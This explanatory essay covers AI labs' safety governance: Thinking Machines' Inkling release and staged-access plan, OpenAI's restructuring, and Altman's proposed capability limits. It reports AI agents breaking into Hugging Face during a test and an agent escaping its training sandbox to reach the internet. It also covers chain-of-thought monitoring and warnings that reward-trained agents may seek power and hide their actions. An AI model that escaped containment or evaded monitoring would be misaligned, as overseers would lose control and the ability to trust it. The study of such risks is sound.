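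In February 2025 she founded Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Zoph joined her, as did Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had also signed the 2023 statement. They wanted to build AI that works with people, while much of the industry was trying to build systems that work alone. The company now describes its mission as building "AI that extends human will and judgment". Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune existing models by training them further on their own data. The company has also previewed "interaction models", designed for people to collaborate with as they work.

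The company raised $2 billion by July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Wikiwand's *Thinking Machines Lab*. Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, which also back SSI. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* later reported that the company was negotiating a new round that would value it at $40 billion or more, and hoped to raise at least $1 billion. In September 2026, Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the amount to be raised at $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia.

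Murati's company has had trouble keeping staff. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in October 2025. By November, about a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to a Russian-language report by Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Zoph returned to OpenAI with two colleagues in January 2026.

*Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) describes Murati's June 2026 interview with Bloomberg as her first major public appearance in 18 months. She argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks. She had seen one such check fail at OpenAI, where the board dismissed Altman as chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. However, press reports in 2025 said that her vote on her own company's board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If so, her company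 has less of a check on its leader than OpenAI had then, because the other directors could not remove her.

### Inkling and staged access

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. The model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts, which reduces the computing power needed to run it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that in the final phase of training the company used data generated by other open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

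The company said Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 29.7% without tools, against 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Inkling is free to download, but running the full version takes at least two terabytes of graphics memory, or sixteen Nvidia H200 chips. Most people would have to rent access from a company that hosts it.

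Releasing weights is irreversible, and users can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* therefore describes tests with and without those refusals. Company staff checked whether Inkling would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, and tried harmful prompts in 17 languages. Before release, four outside organisations tested it: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous scientific and hacking skills, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Staff also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and these gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did.

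Inkling refused harmful requests fairly well for an open model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 78% on the hostile prompts in FORTRESS, which tests whether models resist requests for dangerous help. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, scored 36%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 96%. Inkling still sometimes complied when a user disguised a harmful request as role-play or asked indirectly. The company advised developers to add their own filters.

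Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. This test is reasonable for one release by a company behind the frontier, but it would be a poor rule for the industry. If every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, each release can be slightly riskier than the last and still pass. The test also gives no guidance to whoever has the strongest model. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

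It proposes widening access to stronger models in stages. A limited group would first use the model on the company's servers, so that defenders could find and patch weaknesses before attackers got the same tool. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company can watch for misuse and cut people off until that last step. It would move to the next stage only when the evidence supported doing so, and might never release the weights of some models. It is also studying whether developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, especially in biology, where much of that knowledge comes from particular documents. It concedes that a capable model might work out the missing parts.

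The proposal does not yet specify what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what would stop a release, but the company has promised a fuller framework. It first used the plan on 5 November 2026, when it launched Inkling 2 Small on its own servers only. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said the weights would follow "next week", once outside safety testing was complete. Customers could therefore use and fine-tune the model before the outside testers had finished, and the company had announced when it would release the weights before it had all the results. A week also gives defenders very little time to learn from the earlier stage.

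### Secrecy, openness and the race

Sutskever's main fear is a machine that does not care about people, which is close to the danger in the 2023 statement. Thinking Machines writes more about misuse and about a few labs controlling a technology that everyone else depends on, though it also had Inkling tested for signs that the model might escape human control. The two companies have therefore reached opposite conclusions about secrecy. Sutskever had already said in March 2023 that OpenAI was wrong to share its research so freely, and SSI takes that view much further by staying silent. Secrecy makes it harder for a careless rival to copy a dangerous method. Thinking Machines in effect argues that secrecy also keeps out people who could find the flaws. It points out that researchers discovered how easily refusals can be removed only because they could study open weights.

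Outsiders can currently judge Murati's approach far better than Sutskever's, because they can download Inkling and repeat many of its tests, whereas SSI has given them nothing to examine. But Inkling is well behind the frontier, and its good results do not show that open release would be safe for a superintelligence. Sutskever is working on the harder problem and may have made progress in private.

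One objection to both companies is that each adds a competitor to a race its founder considers dangerous. Every new lab competes for the same chips and researchers, and gives the others another reason to hurry. Sutskever had co-written OpenAI's May 2023 proposal that the leading developers coordinate their work on superintelligence, which gets harder as their number grows. Thinking Machines also helps others compete by giving them a model to build on. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis calculated that the model would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were public.

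SSI has answered that it can stay out of the commercial race because it has nothing to sell. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, and he now sees value in earlier releases. In the Patel interview, he also predicted that companies would become much more cautious and cooperate more on safety as AI became visibly powerful. If he is right, one more lab may do little harm, but that depends on how his competitors behave.

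Murati's company answers that without strong open models, expertise would be concentrated in a few labs, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern AI. It can add that, as Axios observed, it has so far competed on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. But Axios also reported that the company was already training more powerful successors to Inkling. Its defence depends partly on staying behind the frontier, and the billions it is trying to raise would help it catch up. SSI could speed up the race even without a product on sale. Globes expects that if SSI's rumoured method works and rivals learn to copy it, models will need fewer chips and the advantage of scale will shrink, which would let more companies compete.

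## Altman and D'Angelo stay at OpenAI

Altman and D'Angelo are the two signatories who kept their power at OpenAI. Altman ran the company and spoke for it, while D'Angelo sat on the board committee that can hold back a new model. In 2025 Altman argued against the kind of government check he had asked for in 2023, but by the end of 2026 he wanted AI companies to limit how intelligent their systems become.

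### Altman's retreat from licensing

Altman and Brockman replied jointly to Leike's public criticism of May 2024. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI" and that experience with real systems would help. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* took this to mean that OpenAI would rather test safety on products in development than anticipate a hypothetical superintelligence. OpenAI releases systems step by step and learns from what happens, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the company's nervousness about publishing GPT-2 had been "a misplaced worry", but had led it to this method.

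In a July 2024 op-ed, Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and said he wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over an authoritarian kind (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). Anyone who accepts this has a reason to be wary of slowing down, since a pause at home might let an authoritarian government catch up.

On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if companies needed government approval before releasing powerful models. He asked for a single, light federal framework. Two years earlier he had asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that could license the most capable systems and withdraw the licence. Licensing a developer is different from approving each model, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But an agency that can withdraw a licence can in practice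 block a release, so Altman was now arguing against much of what had made his earlier proposal strict. The politics had also changed, as reflected in the 2025 hearing's title, "Winning the AI Race".

In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it and was beginning to aim at superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he argued that the takeoff had already started and felt less strange than people had expected. He wanted developers to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country held too much of it. He did not discuss extinction, or what developers should do if they could build superintelligence before solving alignment.

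OpenAI came closer to answering that in a November 2025 post, covered in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. The company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and that the whole field might have to slow down as AI became able to improve itself.

### The reorganisation and the planned listing

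Meanwhile, OpenAI was becoming a more ordinary business. In December 2024 it had proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control of the commercial arm. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different one on 28 October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

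The Foundation can still appoint and remove the Group's directors, so on paper the nonprofit kept its main power. But when the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, so most of the people who are supposed to check the business also direct it. Delaware's attorney general obtained one safeguard against this, a requirement that the Group's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

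In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both its boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw this as the clearest sign yet that the company was preparing to go public, possibly in 2027. In *Our principles* Altman conceded that it looked "weird" for OpenAI to buy so much compute with relatively little revenue, and said it did so because he believes in a future of universal prosperity. A listing would help pay for that compute, but it would also bring in shareholders who lose money when the company delays a model.

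### Altman at the Security Council

By April 2026 Altman was again writing about slowing down. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further with our work". In August he told the podcaster David Senra he was also worried that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

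In July, OpenAI's own agents had given Altman a reason for concern when they broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an internal test. On 22 September the company asked the United States to lead the development of global technical standards (Reuters, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, 2026). The next day Altman addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

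*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman named two main dangers: people could lose control of the future to AI, and AI could concentrate power in too few hands. He said companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. He asked for common standards for testing models and assessing risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for incidents to be reported rapidly.

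He also told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that standard would end frontier development, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. His demand for a strong case before training is more practical, and meeting it would require far more of a developer than the 2023 statement did. But somebody has to judge whether the case is strong enough, and a binding international arrangement looked unlikely. President Trump said the United States "rejects" global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

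### The September pause

Altman told the Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past." OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models three days earlier, on 20 September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment used for training and gained limited access to the internet. It did not resume until 1 October. Axios had reported that in August OpenAI also suspended some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks.

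*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what OpenAI changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually probe the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe, and it now reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. In 2015 Altman had suggested that beyond a certain point, developers should work only on computers cut off from any network, and OpenAI adopted something close to that after an escape.

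The pause is the best evidence that Altman's warnings affect what OpenAI does. It lasted eleven days, far less than the six months proposed in the 2023 pause letter, but it covered the company's strongest models, and OpenAI did not wait for its competitors to join. However, OpenAI paused in response to an accident. Two months later, Altman proposed stopping if a model became too capable, but OpenAI has not yet shown that it would do so.

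### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that AI should give people more power over their lives, and that this belief was "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future.

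Their first principle is that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They reason that even a perfectly aligned AI might be so far beyond human understanding that it "may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes further than *The Gentle Singularity*, in which Altman treated alignment as the main obstacle. If good aims are not enough to keep a system under control, progress in alignment alone cannot justify raising the limits. People would also have to get better at understanding what the system does.

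The second principle is that a developer must show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or whether people can reliably keep track of what a model is doing. One current method is to read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar proposal on 22 November, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expected the main ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable as models improve. He wanted developers to stop at a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

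For this to work, developers need a measure that they can all use, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

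A model would score 1 if it always gave the right token a probability of 1, and 2 if it always gave it a probability of one half. Lower scores mean better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7, which is a perplexity of roughly 2 if he is using natural logarithms. He did not know what those capabilities would be. Part of the case for a limit based on perplexity is that nobody has to guess which dangerous skill will appear.

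Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. Faisal adds that they set no timetable and gave governments no role. Like Altman's 2023 proposal, their plan requires developers to meet safety conditions above a threshold of capability, but it omits the licensing agency that would have enforced those conditions.

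Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is right about the post's immediate effect, because a limit without a number cannot stop anyone. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a satirical headline, with the head of one of the biggest AI companies fearing that AI was moving too fast and wishing aloud that someone could do something about it.

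OpenAI argues that a cautious lab needs shared rules, or less cautious rivals will overtake it. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI is right that if one company stops and the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous system slightly later, from a developer that cares less about safety. But that does not justify a leading lab refusing to slow down at all. On the day the post appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Short delays are evidently possible without an agreement, though shared rules would matter more for a delay long enough for a company to lose its lead.

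Perplexity also has problems. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character, but they would also have to test on the same text. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

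Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own figures in return, but he raised a deeper difficulty in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese-language report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

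Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because a naive per-token comparison would count against the company, but Kaplan's examples are all OpenAI models. They show that perplexity cannot be the only limit, though OpenAI had not proposed that it should be.

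In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that AI companies have a plan for keeping people in charge. He argues that most of their leaders reject handing control to AI but have no better idea, and that the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman's limits are a partial answer, since they would postpone the problem until people can monitor stronger systems. Both men still expect superintelligence to come, and they leave society to decide how far beyond people it should go.

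### D'Angelo and the Safety and Security Committee

D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and was the only director to keep his seat through the crisis of November 2023. His work at Quora creates a conflict of interest, because Quora is both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. Its chatbot service, Poe, offers models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Eleven days before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI launched customised chatbots called GPTs, which resembled the bots people could already build on Poe. The timing made some observers suspicious, but no evidence has emerged that the launch influenced D'Angelo's vote. His conflict of interest continued after Altman returned.

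D'Angelo has had his most direct responsibility for risk as a member of the Safety and Security Committee. The board created it on 28 May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safety procedures. Taylor led it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions as chief executive. In September 2024 the board made the committee independent and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone.

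OpenAI's staff brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. Terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware in 2025 strengthened the committee's position. The committee belongs to the Foundation, its chair may not sit on the Group's board, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a model, so outsiders have little idea how willing it is to use these powers.

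Outsiders know even less about D'Angelo's part. He has given interviews about Poe and the progress of AI, but has said very little in public about AI risk and appears to have published no essay on extinction or how OpenAI should guard against it. He may have argued for or against caution in private. In October 2025, OpenAI named him a director of both the Foundation and the Group.

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. On 9 September 2026 he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and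 stressed that these were subjective estimates.

OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve their successors, which would do still more research. Within six months, he argued, this might produce more algorithmic progress than the previous decade had, and lead to superintelligence. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If developers build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

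A committee whose best-known power is to stop a release might act too late to prevent this. The agent that escaped in September was still in training, and the acceleration Christiano fears could happen entirely inside a company. OpenAI now reviews models before staff use them, which partly addresses the problem. Christiano thinks companies should slow development when necessary, and he asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".
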